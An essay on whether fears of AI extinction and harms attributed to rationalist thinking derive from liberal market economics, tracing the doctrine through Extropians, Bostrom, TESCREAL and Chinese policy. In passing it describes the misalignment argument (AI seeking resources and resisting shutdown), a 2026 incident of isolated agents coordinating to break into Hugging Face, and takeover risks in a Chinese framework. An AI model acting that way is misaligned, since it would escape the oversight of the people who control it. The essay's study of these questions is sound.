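# Liberal political economy and the fear of AI: whether the risks attributed to AI and to rationalist thinking come from market society or from the ideas themselves

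## What the claim says and what liberalism means in it

The political economy of liberalism is the economic order that liberal thinkers have long defended, based on private property, free contract, competition between firms, and a state that mainly corrects market failures. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Several critics of the AI safety movement argue that people who warn of extinction from AI take market society for granted, and that the dangers they describe are really those of capitalism. A related criticism concerns harms that some writers blame on "rationalist" thinking, the style of reasoning from which many of the warnings came.

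### The alarm of September 2026

These criticisms are years old, but they reached a much larger audience in the autumn of 2026. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reported that his post had more than 125 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the belief. He put the chance of this happening within the next decade at above 10 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* Both men fear a future system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it. Hubinger called the risk from present models low, and Coxon told CNN that there is no risk of extinction right now,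 according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a profile of Coxon, describes sharply different reactions to him. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed with him more than he disagreed. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. Some promoters of AI saw a coordinated plot to bring in global regulation that would favour the biggest companies.

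Talk of a plot is a theory about where the warnings come from, and commentators with quite different politics also asked about their origin. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complained that journalists had hardly looked into where the claims came from. A writer at Talking Points Memo, an American news site, noted Coxon's years among London's rationalists and judged much of that world's thinking absurd, but added that its absurdity would not make AI safe. That caution is right, because a debunking argument tries to show that what caused a belief has no connection with whether it is true. Even when the argument succeeds, it shows only that the belief is unjustified, and an unjustified belief can still be true.

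Meanwhile, the older dispute over the danger itself continued. The blogger Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined, and that September he explained why in an open letter that also gave four arguments that AI is less dangerous than Alexander fears. Alexander answered the four in order in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. In November, Pinker (2026) returned to the dispute at length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*

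### The argument for AI existential risk

The core argument is that AI systems have become more capable with each generation and nothing obvious stops this at the human level. For Alexander, it is enough that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 and that some later model will surpass human beings. Developers train such a system on enormous amounts of data until it performs well, rather than writing its goals line by line, so it may end up pursuing something they did not intend, which researchers call misalignment. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off, so systems with very different goals would seek the same means (the thesis of instrumental convergence). If such a system can also outplan the people who would correct it, they lose control of it, and humanity may die out as a side effect. The standard example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's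 paperclip maximiser, a superintelligent machine that is instructed to make as many paperclips as possible and, without any malice, turns all available matter, including people, into paperclips or the means of making them.

People who accept the argument differ widely on how likely the outcome is. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, are close to certain; *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview* gives Yudkowsky's figure as 99.5 per cent and Soares's as above 95. Pinker reports that Alexander's estimates are between one in five and one in three. Pinker himself rejects the argument's first step. He thinks intelligence cannot increase without limit, because an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems and not others, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

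*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) makes the empirical objection that nobody had yet observed sustained self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness or lethal misalignment. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found ways to coordinate and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models. Singal recounts the episode for general readers in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*. Nobody died, and the break-in was far from a takeover, but AI systems did serious damage that their makers neither intended nor noticed, which a sceptic could still treat as hypothetical in 2025.

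The doctrine of technological existential risk, or the doctrine for short, combines the belief that this danger exists with the judgement that it belongs among the world's top priorities. Some critics accept that advanced AI could be dangerous and dispute only its priority.

### Rationalists, effective altruists and AI safety communities

The rationalists are a community that formed around Yudkowsky's writings and the forum LessWrong, with no particular connection to Descartes. Their stated aim is to overcome bias and think more clearly, and they rely heavily on probability and decision theory. Yudkowsky at first wanted to speed up the creation of superintelligent AI, but became its best-known opponent after he concluded that nobody knew how to steer it.

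Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to look for the ways to do the most good. *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (Crary, 2023), a hostile account by a philosopher at the New School in New York, traces the movement to the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, whose first concerns were global poverty and factory farming. Some members later adopted longtermism, the view that protecting humanity's distant future is a moral priority, and effective altruism became a main source of money and staff for AI safety. But effective altruists don't all agree about AI. Peter Singer, whose ethics inspired the movement, plays down existential risk and would rather focus on people who are suffering now.

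AI safety communities are the overlapping networks of researchers, funders, forums and advocacy groups that work on catastrophic risk from AI. Many of their members are rationalists or effective altruists. Others are neither, such as Geoffrey Hinton, who came to worry about AI through his career in computer science and won a Nobel prize for his part in developing it. The networks also extend into AI companies. Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* notes that rationalists and effective altruists are common both among the people who develop AI and among those who warn about it.

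### Four meanings of "liberalism"

Anyone who calls the doctrine liberal has to say in which sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liberalism* (1996) opens with the warning that the word "fractures into a variety of types and competing visions". At least four of these appear in arguments about AI.

The economic sense of liberalism matters most here. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) define liberalism as market economies under democratic government, where the government's economic task is to fix market failures. If a factory poisons a river, for example, the damage is an externality, a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision. Liberal institutions respond with lawsuits or taxes that make the owner pay, but the factory stays privately owned.

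Liberalism is also a political philosophy of rights and limited government. John Locke held that people are naturally free to act without asking anyone's permission, and John Stuart Mill put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict that freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this presumption in favour of freedom as fundamental to liberal thought. Liberals have disagreed for well over a century about how much private property and free trade it requires, so a person can hold the philosophy and want markets to play a much smaller role.

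Neoliberalism came later, and scholars describe it in two somewhat different ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Neoliberalism* (2021) describes it as the doctrine of F. A. Hayek, Milton Friedman and James Buchanan, who favoured capitalist institutions, a constitutionally limited democracy and a modest welfare state. The entry denies that these thinkers recommended profit-seeking as a way of life. A reference article, also titled *Neoliberalism*, instead defines it as a desire to expand the market mechanism "to all areas of life". Most accounts include a programme of extending markets and using the state to build and protect them, which is the meaning that matters here.

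Finally, "liberal" is an American party label for someone on the centre-left, usually a Democrat, who tends to favour more regulation and welfare spending. This meaning reflects a political tradition that, as an early edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liberalism* observes, has varied from country to country. The difference in meaning causes confusion about AI. A columnist in The Irish Times notes that technology billionaires moved to Donald Trump partly because he promised to repeal Joe Biden's rules on AI. They were defending economic freedom, a liberal principle, against a policy of American liberals.

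The premises that longtermists are liberals and that liberalism means expanding markets into all of life don't show that longtermists are working to expand markets, because the two premises use different senses of "liberalism". The first has some support, since Goldstein and Salib call longtermists "faint-hearted liberals" who rarely advocate openly illiberal policies, but by liberalism they mean markets together with democracy. The second is true only of neoliberalism, and only on the broader of its two definitions. The conclusion also conflicts with Goldstein and Salib's claim that longtermists have too little faith in markets. MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse worry that whoever first reaches the resources of space will keep them, and they discuss (without endorsing) collective ownership, equal shares for everyone and a ban on development. Goldstein and Salib compare this pattern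 of reasoning to Marx's.

Moral theory is another reason to keep the senses of liberalism separate. Crary traces longtermism to utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing. But Friedman said he had never accepted utilitarianism, and Hayek and Buchanan also rejected it. So showing that longtermism is utilitarian does not show that it is neoliberal, and is some evidence against the link.

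### Five separate claims

The critique contains at least five claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The descent claim is that, historically, the doctrine grew out of liberal thought. For example, longtermists add up everyone's welfare from an impartial standpoint, as did Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian who called that standpoint "the point of view of the universe". In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan traces a different line, from the nuclear strategists of the RAND Corporation in the 1950s through Yudkowsky's circle to Bostrom and the effective altruists. Even if he is right that the doctrine descends from these cold warriors and mathematicians, somebody would still have to show that the line is a liberal one.

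A paperclip maximiser consumes everything within reach to produce more of a single thing, and some critics say a company does the same in pursuit of profit. The portrait claim is that the feared machine depicts the capitalist firm. The writer Ted Chiang popularised the comparison in 2017, and the Irish Times columnist repeated it in September 2026, describing the apocalyptic scenario as a metaphor for "rampant capitalism".

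The economic-man claim is that theorists of AI risk took their model of an agent from economics and mistook an economist's simplification for a fact about minds. Economists have long worked with a simplified person who ranks all the options on one scale and takes the best. Theorists of AI risk often work with an expected-utility maximiser, an agent that always picks the action with the highest probability-weighted value by its own scale. If such an agent measured value in paperclips, it would choose a one-in-ten chance of a million over a certain 50,000, because a tenth of a million is 100,000. The two models do resemble each other. Buchanan thought that economic man could be "seen to maximize almost anything at all", which would include paperclips.

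According to the market-cause claim, competition makes AI development dangerous. For example, a company that wants six more months for testing releases its model now because a rival is about to release one. Coxon told Axios, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also said, as Mint reports, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, so he was predicting the effect of the pressure rather than reporting it. Some of those who make the claim support free markets. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* is by an economist who has a Chicago doctorate and wrote a free-market textbook, and who now thinks that markets are probably leading humanity towards a machine that kills everyone.

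A related worry blames markets for harms from AI that stays under control and works exactly as its makers intend. Butterick's *Extinction-level capitalism* argues that such AI would concentrate capital and so corrode liberal democracy, even if no one used it maliciously. Econlib's *Neoliberalism on Trial* replies to Evgeny Morozov, who expects general AI to support neoliberalism.

The last claim, the interest claim, is that the doctrine serves the people who fund it or profit from it. The *Irish Times* columnist reasons that if a product could wipe out humanity, investors will suppose it could also make them immensely rich. *Humanity in the Age of AI* calls the doctrine an "ideological distraction" from the concentration of computing power. Wallens (2026), in *The End of the World As We (Don’t) Know It*, goes further and treats the warnings as cover for reactionary aims.

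Critics who make the interest claim disagree about what the interest is. O'Sullivan thinks that talk of doom helps AI companies attract large investments and keep regulation minimal. The promoters of AI who attacked Coxon think that its purpose is more regulation, of a kind that only the largest firms can bear. These theories predict opposite behaviour from lobbyists, so evidence for one will often count against the other. Crary's version concerns donors, who can see themselves as "world saviours" and need not ask how they came by their wealth. Coxon left before any of his shares vested, which is evidence against the idea that he issued his warning for money. Such evidence about individuals does not refute Crary's version, because she grants that many longtermists are sincere but denies that their sincerity excuses the movement.

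### How one claim can hold while another fails

The doctrine could descend from liberal thought even if the feared machine resembled no firm, just as probability theory grew out of questions about gambling but an actuary's table does not depict a casino. The machine could also resemble a firm without markets having caused the danger, for example if a government laboratory with no competitors built a machine as single-minded as any profit-seeking company. Finally, markets can cause a danger without giving companies an interest in publicizing it. Competing cigarette companies sold a product that killed their customers, and they profited from playing down the danger.

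Belief in markets does not imply belief in the doctrine either. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares manifestos from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work; the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen; and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies the present harms of AI. MIRI wants governments to halt AI development or control it strictly. Andreessen, who describes markets as "how we take care of people we don't know", wants AI development free of regulation. One text from each camp cannot show how common such combinations of views are, but Andreessen's does show that a committed market liberal can reject the doctrine outright.

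The market-cause claim and the interest claim can conflict. Anyone who blames competition for the risk of extinction has accepted that the risk is real, while people who say that the doctrine serves its backers usually mean that the danger is exaggerated. Profiting from a fear doesn't show that the danger is exaggerated, since makers of smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire. But it would be inconsistent to accuse AI companies of racing humanity to extinction and then dismiss the extinction as a sales pitch, so a critic who makes both claims has to say which danger is real and which is exaggerated. Crary makes this distinction. She holds that present economic arrangements bring catastrophe closer, chiefly has climate change in mind, and objects to longtermists who rank rogue AI above it. The Irish Times columnist makes it too, since he disbelieves the prediction of extinction and keeps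 it only as a metaphor.

None of these authors defends all five claims. O’Sullivan combines the claims about descent and interest, and adds some remarks on the race between companies. The columnist combines the claims about portrait and interest. Crary combines the claim about interest with a philosophical ancestry and a general charge against the economic system. A reader assembles the whole critique from several writers, so a good reply to one of them may not answer the others.

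### Harms blamed on rationalist thinking

"Risks attributed to rationalist thinking" can mean either the AI risks that rationalists warn about or the harm that people blame on the rationalist community's own ideas. The second meaning is separate from everything discussed above. In the essay *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, Duncan (2026), a software engineer, accuses the community of fostering "salvation stories, abusive experiments, race science, and an affection for autocracy". He thinks this history matters now because former members are asking the public to trust them about AI.

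Whether members of a rationalist group mistreated someone and whether a superintelligent machine would be dangerous are separate questions. They are connected because an outsider who cannot check the technical argument has to decide how far to trust the judgement of the people making it. Their record in other matters is some evidence about that judgement, though weak evidence about AI.

For AI, the question about market society is whether competition between companies produces the danger. The question also changes when the harm is to people in or near the rationalist community. It is then whether the community's ideas did the damage, or whether the cause was something that many workplaces and social circles share, such as dependence on the same few people for income, housing and friends.

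## Where the doctrine of existential risk came from

The best evidence that the doctrine descends from liberal thought is a history that begins in 1988, when two students at the University of Southern California started a magazine, *Extropy*. They were Max O'Connor, a British philosopher who later renamed himself Max More, and Tom Bell, who often wrote as Tom Morrow. Both were transhumanists who hoped to use technology to expand human abilities so far that our descendants would no longer be human in today's sense. Their word "extropy" is an invented opposite of entropy, the measure of disorder in physics. More's *The Extropian Principles* (1998) defines it as the extent of a system's "intelligence, information, order, vitality, and capacity for improvement".

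### The Extropians and spontaneous order

Max More combined this hope with free-market economics. Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) lists "spontaneous order" among the original principles of extropianism, along with "boundless expansion" and "dynamic optimism". Hayek used the phrase "spontaneous order" for patterns that arise from many people's separate choices without anyone designing them. In one of his examples, tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it, though few know what caused the shortage. He thought no planner could collect all the scattered knowledge that goes into such a price.

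Duncan Bell and Apolline Taillandier's history of transhumanist politics, *Cosmos-Politanism* (2024), shows how far the Extropians took this idea. Max More thought that economic success reflected moral superiority, and that concern for equality could not justify interfering with individual rights. Hayek had wanted a limited state, but most Extropians wanted none. They wanted private companies to take over defence, policing and money, and contracts to protect property. Tom Bell proposed Extropia, a settlement in international waters that would be "a society based on real consent". Max More had greater hopes for outer space, because he expected Earth to remain "statist".

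All this is an extreme form of liberal political economy. But the Extropians were not very afraid of technology, and their economics gave them little reason to be. They believed that order emerges by itself once governments stop coercing people, so faster invention with fewer rules should be good. Anyone who traces the doctrine of existential risk to the Extropians therefore has to explain how it came from a movement so optimistic about technology.

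Part of the explanation is that one market enthusiast in these circles had worried about catastrophe from the start. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) described machines that would build almost anything atom by atom. They could cure diseases and clean the air, but they could also produce vast arsenals very quickly. That same year, he and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute to prepare the world for this technology and make it safe. Bell and Taillandier count the book among the acknowledged forerunners of Bostrom's work on existential risk. Drexler also admired markets, and in 1988 he and Mark Miller wrote a paper on using them to coordinate computer systems. At least one influential person therefore both believed in markets and feared a runaway technology two years before *Extropy* appeared.

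### The mailing lists

*The Extropian Creed*, by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, reports that the magazine had several thousand subscribers before it moved to the web in 1997. The Extropians' email list probably mattered more. Bostrom recalls that many people first came across transhumanist ideas there in the mid-1990s, and he names the economist Robin Hanson among its more thoughtful regulars. Bostrom also posted there, as did Yudkowsky, who joined as a teenager. A decade later Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote together on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, from which LessWrong grew.

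Yudkowsky also started a mailing list, SL4. The name stands for "Shock Level 4", the top of a scale he had devised for how startling an idea about the future is. Maisonneuve (2010), a Canadian magazine, describes the early Singularity Institute (now MIRI) as essentially this list, with a small readership of transhumanists, Extropians and a few AI researchers. It reports "intense anxiety mixed with excited anticipation" in the early discussions, and some of the participants felt both.

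The mailing lists prove that the founders of the doctrine knew the Extropians and argued with them. They are weaker evidence that the founders got their economics from the Extropians. Bostrom remembers that the list and the conferences also attracted people who liked futuristic ideas but were not joiners, and a person can spend years on a mailing list mainly to disagree.

### From the invisible hand to existential risk

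Bostrom disagreed, and in 1998 he and the British utilitarian David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association (WTA), an organisation for transhumanists of all political views that they hoped would also be academically respectable. Hughes's *Transhumanist politics, 1700 to the near future* (2009) gives a more plainly political motive, that European transhumanists organised the WTA partly in reaction to the Extropians' free-market views. The WTA brought social democrats and neoliberals together around a liberal-democratic statement of aims. More himself moved in a similar direction, later replacing "spontaneous order" with "open society", a principle of opposing authoritarian control and spreading power widely.

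Bostrom broke with laissez-faire most clearly in a 2004 paper on human evolution. He doubted that the "invisible hand" of competition would preserve things people value but that give nobody a competitive advantage, such as leisure and play. He also wanted the state to subsidise beneficial human enhancements and outlaw harmful ones. Bell and Taillandier treat this as a rejection of both libertarian economics and socialist planning. His position fits the political economy of liberalism quite closely, because it relies mainly on markets and has the state step in where they fail.

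The doctrine's central term dates from 2002, when Bostrom published "Existential Risks" in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. This was the transhumanist movement's own journal, which the WTA had founded as the *Journal of Transhumanism*. Bostrom's original definition refers to intelligent life that originated on Earth rather than to humanity, so it can include machine descendants. One of his examples, which resembles the paperclip maximiser, is a machine that turns the solar system into a giant calculator to solve a mathematical problem.

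Bostrom also included disasters he called "crunches", in which human life goes on but humanity permanently loses the chance to become posthuman. On this view, a world of healthy, peaceful people who stay as they are for a million years could be an existential catastrophe, though hardly anyone outside transhumanism would have classed it with nuclear war.

The reasoning in the 2002 paper also draws on economics. Societies usually learn to manage a danger by trial and error, but nobody can learn from a disaster that kills everyone. Markets do not help much either, since a company that makes extinction slightly less likely cannot charge the billions of people who benefit, most of whom are not yet born. Economists call such a benefit a public good and expect markets to supply too little of it. Bostrom used this standard argument for state action to justify international cooperation and, in later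 work, much more drastic measures.

The doctrine does descend from liberal thought by this route, though partly through a quarrel in which its founders left the most market-friendly group in transhumanism. The fear of catastrophe helped to push others in the same direction. Hughes observes that the anti-state right lost influence among transhumanists in the 2000s as they began to think seriously about regulation and security. He was a leading figure on the left of the movement and may have welcomed this change too readily. Still, it is the opposite of what one would expect if worrying about extinction were a way of defending free markets.

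### Taillandier's history of the change

The historian of political thought Apolline Taillandier has studied this change in the most detail. Taillandier's doctoral thesis at Sciences Po in Paris, *In the name of posthumanity* (2021), argues that transhumanists took over familiar liberal arguments, departed from them in places, and so redrew the boundaries of liberalism. Ideas about a posthuman future then entered liberal moral theory, policy analysis and even machine learning.

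Her essay *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat* compares libertarian, liberal and conservative visions of the posthuman. The stories she finds in them include revolutionary change, gradual progress through the ethical use of enhancement technologies, and the reduction of existential risk so that intelligence and civilisation survive in the long term. These seem to correspond to the libertarian, liberal and conservative visions respectively. If so, reducing existential risk belongs to the conservative strand of transhumanism, at least in the sense that its first aim is to prevent loss. A critic who calls the doctrine liberal would then have to explain why the leading historian of its liberal roots classes it as conservative.

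Another of her articles, *"Staring into the Singularity" and other Posthuman Tales*, borrows its title from an essay that Yudkowsky wrote in the 1990s. It covers projects for freezing the dead (cryonics), nanotechnology and superintelligent AI. Taillandier distinguishes three ways transhumanists expected the posthuman future to arrive, which she calls Promethean, spontaneous and scalar. She describes all three as liberal accounts of who makes history.

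Her sources limit how much this can prove. The thesis examines American, British and transnational "sites of liberal thought" from the early 1960s onwards, and the article on posthuman tales uses mainly American material from the same period. For their joint history, Bell and Taillandier added the papers of one earlier futurist, UNESCO's digitised documents and the archive of the Extropians' mailing list. These are good evidence of what prominent transhumanists wrote and how their language changed. But studying sites of liberal thought is bound to turn up liberalism, and it cannot show how much of the doctrine came from elsewhere.

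The leaders' writings also don't show what ordinary members believed. Hughes cites polls in which roughly 40 to 50 per cent of transhumanists placed themselves on the left, from communists and left-wing anarchists to American liberals, while only about a quarter were on the economic right. By 2009, at least, believers in unregulated markets were a minority of the movement their predecessors had organised.

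### Turing, Wiener and Good

Several scientists had described machines escaping human control decades before anyone called himself an Extropian. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, argued in a 1951 lecture in Manchester, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", that once machines could think they would soon outstrip us. He said that they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so we should expect them to take control at some stage. He referred his listeners to *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's 1872 novel, in which a society has destroyed its machines for fear of being ruled by them.

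The mathematician Norbert Wiener came closer to the modern argument in a 1960 article in *Science*. He pointed out that machines that learn can develop strategies their makers did not foresee, and that they act much faster than people do. By the time the operators understand what a machine is doing, it may be too late to stop it. Wiener concluded that people who start something they cannot interrupt had better be sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want. Researchers named this problem misalignment more than fifty years later.

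Wiener fits poorly with the claim that the doctrine descends from pro-market thought, because he distrusted markets. In *Cybernetics* (1948) he attacked the belief that free competition regulates itself, which he called an official article of faith in the United States. The Extropians admired his picture of human intelligence struggling against entropy but mostly ignored his doubts about progress.

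The third early source is the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker. In 1965 he reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than any human at every such activity could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Bostrom credits Good with the first clear statement of this hypothesis and quotes his remark that the first such machine "is the last invention that man need ever make". The quotation stops there, but Good went on to add the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

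None of the three men's arguments uses a premise about property, prices or competition. All three lived in liberal societies, but if that is enough to show descent from liberalism, then most of twentieth-century computer science descends from it too, and the descent claim is too weak to support any criticism of the doctrine. The belief that AI is dangerous seems to have come largely from people who were thinking about machines. Transhumanists added the view that extinction would prevent an enormous posthuman future as well as kill everyone alive.

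### Socialist ancestors

Even that view of the stakes is older than liberal transhumanism. Bell and Taillandier begin their history with two British scientists of the 1920s, the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane and the crystallographer J. D. Bernal. Haldane was a socialist who later became a Marxist, and Bernal was already a Marxist. Both thought humanity had to abolish capitalism before it could remake itself, and both looked to the Soviet Union as a model of a society organised by science.

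Many of the doctrine's themes appear in their work, including the risk of extinction from technology, an indifferent majority and a far-sighted few who secure the long-term future. Haldane thought that humanity had to "adjust its morality to its powers" to survive, and that without deliberate effort it might die out like the dodo. In his story "The Last Judgment" (1927), descendants of humanity on Venus look back over 40 million years. People on Earth had damaged the planet in their search for new sources of energy, and most were complacent about it. A small minority took the danger seriously, explored space and eventually reached Venus.

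In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), Bernal worried that once enhanced and unmodified humans existed side by side, the enhanced might dominate or exterminate the rest. He thought space colonies could prevent this, and imagined that Earth might become "a human zoo", so well managed that its inhabitants would not realise they were being observed. Today's writers express much the same fear about superintelligent machines.

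Bell and Taillandier describe how liberals, during and after the Cold War, took over many of these ambitions and dropped the attack on capitalism. They do not conclude that the doctrine is socialist. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was a liberal internationalist who rejected Soviet planning. F. M. Esfandiary, an Iranian-American futurist whom More later claimed as a forerunner, is a more mixed case. Libertarians liked his contempt for governments, but he also expected technology to make private property obsolete, and in 1974 one reviewer complained of his "outdated socialist economic views".

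In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), Hughes argued for a social-democratic strand, "democratic transhumanism", that would combine human enhancement with equality. He traces it more to the French Enlightenment, with its strong democratic state, than to the British and American versions, which favoured market freedom. Whether this counts against a liberal origin depends on how "liberal" is defined. Bell and Taillandier use the word for everyone from social-democratic liberals to libertarians, as long as they accept the primacy of individual liberty and a capitalist economy. Under that definition, moderate social democrats count as liberals, and only those who want to replace capitalism are excluded.

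This history supports a narrower version of the descent claim. Liberals did not invent the idea that technology might destroy humanity or open up a cosmic future for it, but the people who turned that idea into today's doctrine were mostly liberals of some kind. Haldane and Bernal saw the economic system as part of the problem, and the liberals left this out. Bostrom, as Bell and Taillandier read him, wants to control dangerous technologies by strengthening existing institutions and has no interest in a world after capitalism. This omission gives some support to critics who complain that the doctrine takes market society for granted.

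### The TESCREAL dispute

Another account of the doctrine's origins is better known than these histories. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, coined the acronym TESCREAL in 2023. According to DAIR's *TESCREAL*, the letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect superhuman intelligence fairly soon, and cosmists have hopes for outer space close to those of extropians.

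Gebru and Torres, in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), argue that these movements form a single bundle of ideologies, which explains why companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do any intellectual task. They trace the bundle's values to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. In their view, the eugenicists' racism, ableism and contempt for the poor survive in the effort to build AGI, while talk of "safety" helps its builders avoid accountability. They would prefer systems built for well-defined tasks, which are easier to test. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres extends this history to the present dispute over AI, arguing that its boosters and doomers have common origins.

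This account is more a rival to the liberal one than a version of it, because eugenics had supporters across the political spectrum. Haldane attacked the racial science of his day but hoped to prevent the "inevitably inefficient one per cent" from being born. Bernal favoured a mixture of eugenics and genetic engineering, and Huxley combined eugenics with liberal internationalism. If Gebru and Torres are right about the doctrine's ancestry, that ancestry includes both Marxists and liberals, and it does not show that the doctrine came from a belief in markets.

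The most detailed reply is Ozy Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, published in Asterisk, a magazine with close links to effective altruism. Brennan mainly objects that the acronym groups together people who disagree about nearly everything. For example, Yudkowsky disagrees sharply with Andreessen, who thinks that anyone who delays AI research will be responsible for deaths that AI could have prevented. Many effective altruists accept the arguments about dangerous AI without accepting transhumanism. Brennan says Torres writes as if everyone who holds one of the seven beliefs held them all.

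But Brennan concedes that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share several assumptions. Both think that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will do much to determine it, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would seem remarkably alike to a medieval peasant because both take voting and free speech for granted. By naming the premises the two men share, the acronym can help outsiders follow the discussion.

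The concession matters because groups with a common ancestry can disagree. Catholics and Lutherans come from the same church and fought wars over what it should teach. Brennan's examples are therefore good evidence against the claim that TESCREAL is a single ideology with a single programme, but they do little to refute the claim that its members have a shared history, which the archive of the Extropians' list largely confirms. Whether eugenics is the important part of that history remains in doubt. Similar attitudes in two periods could be inherited, or the same cause could have produced them in both, and telling these apart would require evidence of who read and taught whom.

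Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, argues in a working paper on effective altruism that turning transhumanism's optimism into a concern for safety was part of a strategy, and that the same people went on advocating the technologies they warned about. This describes Bostrom reasonably well, since he both fears superintelligence and hopes for it, but it fits MIRI poorly, because MIRI campaigns to halt AI development.

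Torres's own opinions are another problem for any theory that ties the fear to one family of ideas. Torres is one of the doctrine's fiercest critics and rejects transhumanism, longtermism and economic growth. Yet Brennan quotes Torres as writing that if advanced technologies keep developing at the current rate, a global catastrophe is "almost certainly a matter of when rather than if". Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, which may have to be permanent.

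### The same fear in China

The fear of losing control of AI appears in official documents in China, where liberalism has little official standing, which suggests that the fear does not depend on liberal premises. In September 2024 a national standards committee for cybersecurity issued an *AI Safety Governance Framework* that lists, among many risks, the possibility that AI will one day acquire resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. The second version, of September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of the framework's general principles.

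Some Chinese scientists go further. In July 2025 Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at Tsinghua University, signed a statement with Hinton and other researchers at a meeting in Shanghai. They warned that future AI systems might act against their operators' intentions, and that the resulting loss of control could be catastrophic or even existential.

Much of this is borrowed. The framework's list of resources, self-copying and power closely resembles the thesis of instrumental convergence, which Western writers had developed years earlier, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has been available in Chinese since 2015. The Shanghai statement came from a series of dialogues meant to bring Chinese and Western scientists together. Yao taught at American universities for decades before moving to Tsinghua in 2004. The Chinese texts therefore cannot show that people outside liberal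 societies would have arrived at the fear independently. Haldane and Bernal are better evidence on that point, because they wrote before there was a liberal transhumanism to borrow from.

Borrowing is a weaker objection to a different conclusion, that people can accept the fear without accepting liberalism. Chinese officials reject many Western ideas, including constitutional limits on the ruling party, and had no need to adopt this one. Their reasons may differ from Bostrom's, though. The party also wants technology to be "controllable" in the sense that companies and users obey the state, so an official who writes about loss of control may mean more than one kind. And the framework lists a machine takeover among many other risks, from leaked data to biased outputs, without giving it the priority it has in the doctrine. The Shanghai statement is much closer to the full doctrine, but it represents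 the views of a small number of scientists.

China is also a poor test of whether markets produce the fear of AI. Its AI companies compete hard with one another and with American ones, so a Chinese official who fears losing control of AI could be responding to the same commercial race as a researcher in San Francisco.

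## Whether the feared machine is a portrait of the capitalist firm

Turing, Wiener and Good could fear thinking machines without assuming anything about markets, but the machine that people fear today may still resemble a company. The best-known version of this comparison is *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017). It begins with a story from Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, about an AI built to pick strawberries. The AI keeps redesigning itself to pick more of them, until it destroys civilisation and covers the Earth in strawberry fields, with no ill will towards the people it kills. Chiang wrote that most people find this absurd, and asked why a surprising number of technologists take it seriously.

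### Chiang's argument

His answer has four steps:

1. Superintelligence is such a poorly defined idea that it could take almost any form "with equal justification". It might be a benevolent genie, or a mathematician who proves theorems too abstract for people to understand.
2. Silicon Valley nevertheless imagines it as a ruthless maximiser, which pursues one goal, ignores the consequences and accepts no outside control.
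3. Silicon Valley's own companies behave like this. They try to grow exponentially, destroy their competitors and end up with a monopoly.
4. The fear is therefore a projection. Technologists expect a future machine to have the attitude that they have themselves.

As evidence of how companies behave, Chiang cites Facebook's old motto, "Move fast and break things", and Uber's use of car loans. To get more drivers with new cars, Uber persuaded people with bad credit to borrow, then deducted the payments from their earnings. He also thinks the strawberry-picking AI and the corporation both lack insight, which in psychology means recognising one's own condition. Nearly every adult can step back and ask whether what they are doing is a good idea. The people who run corporations can presumably do this too, but capitalism rewards them for letting the market decide what is good.

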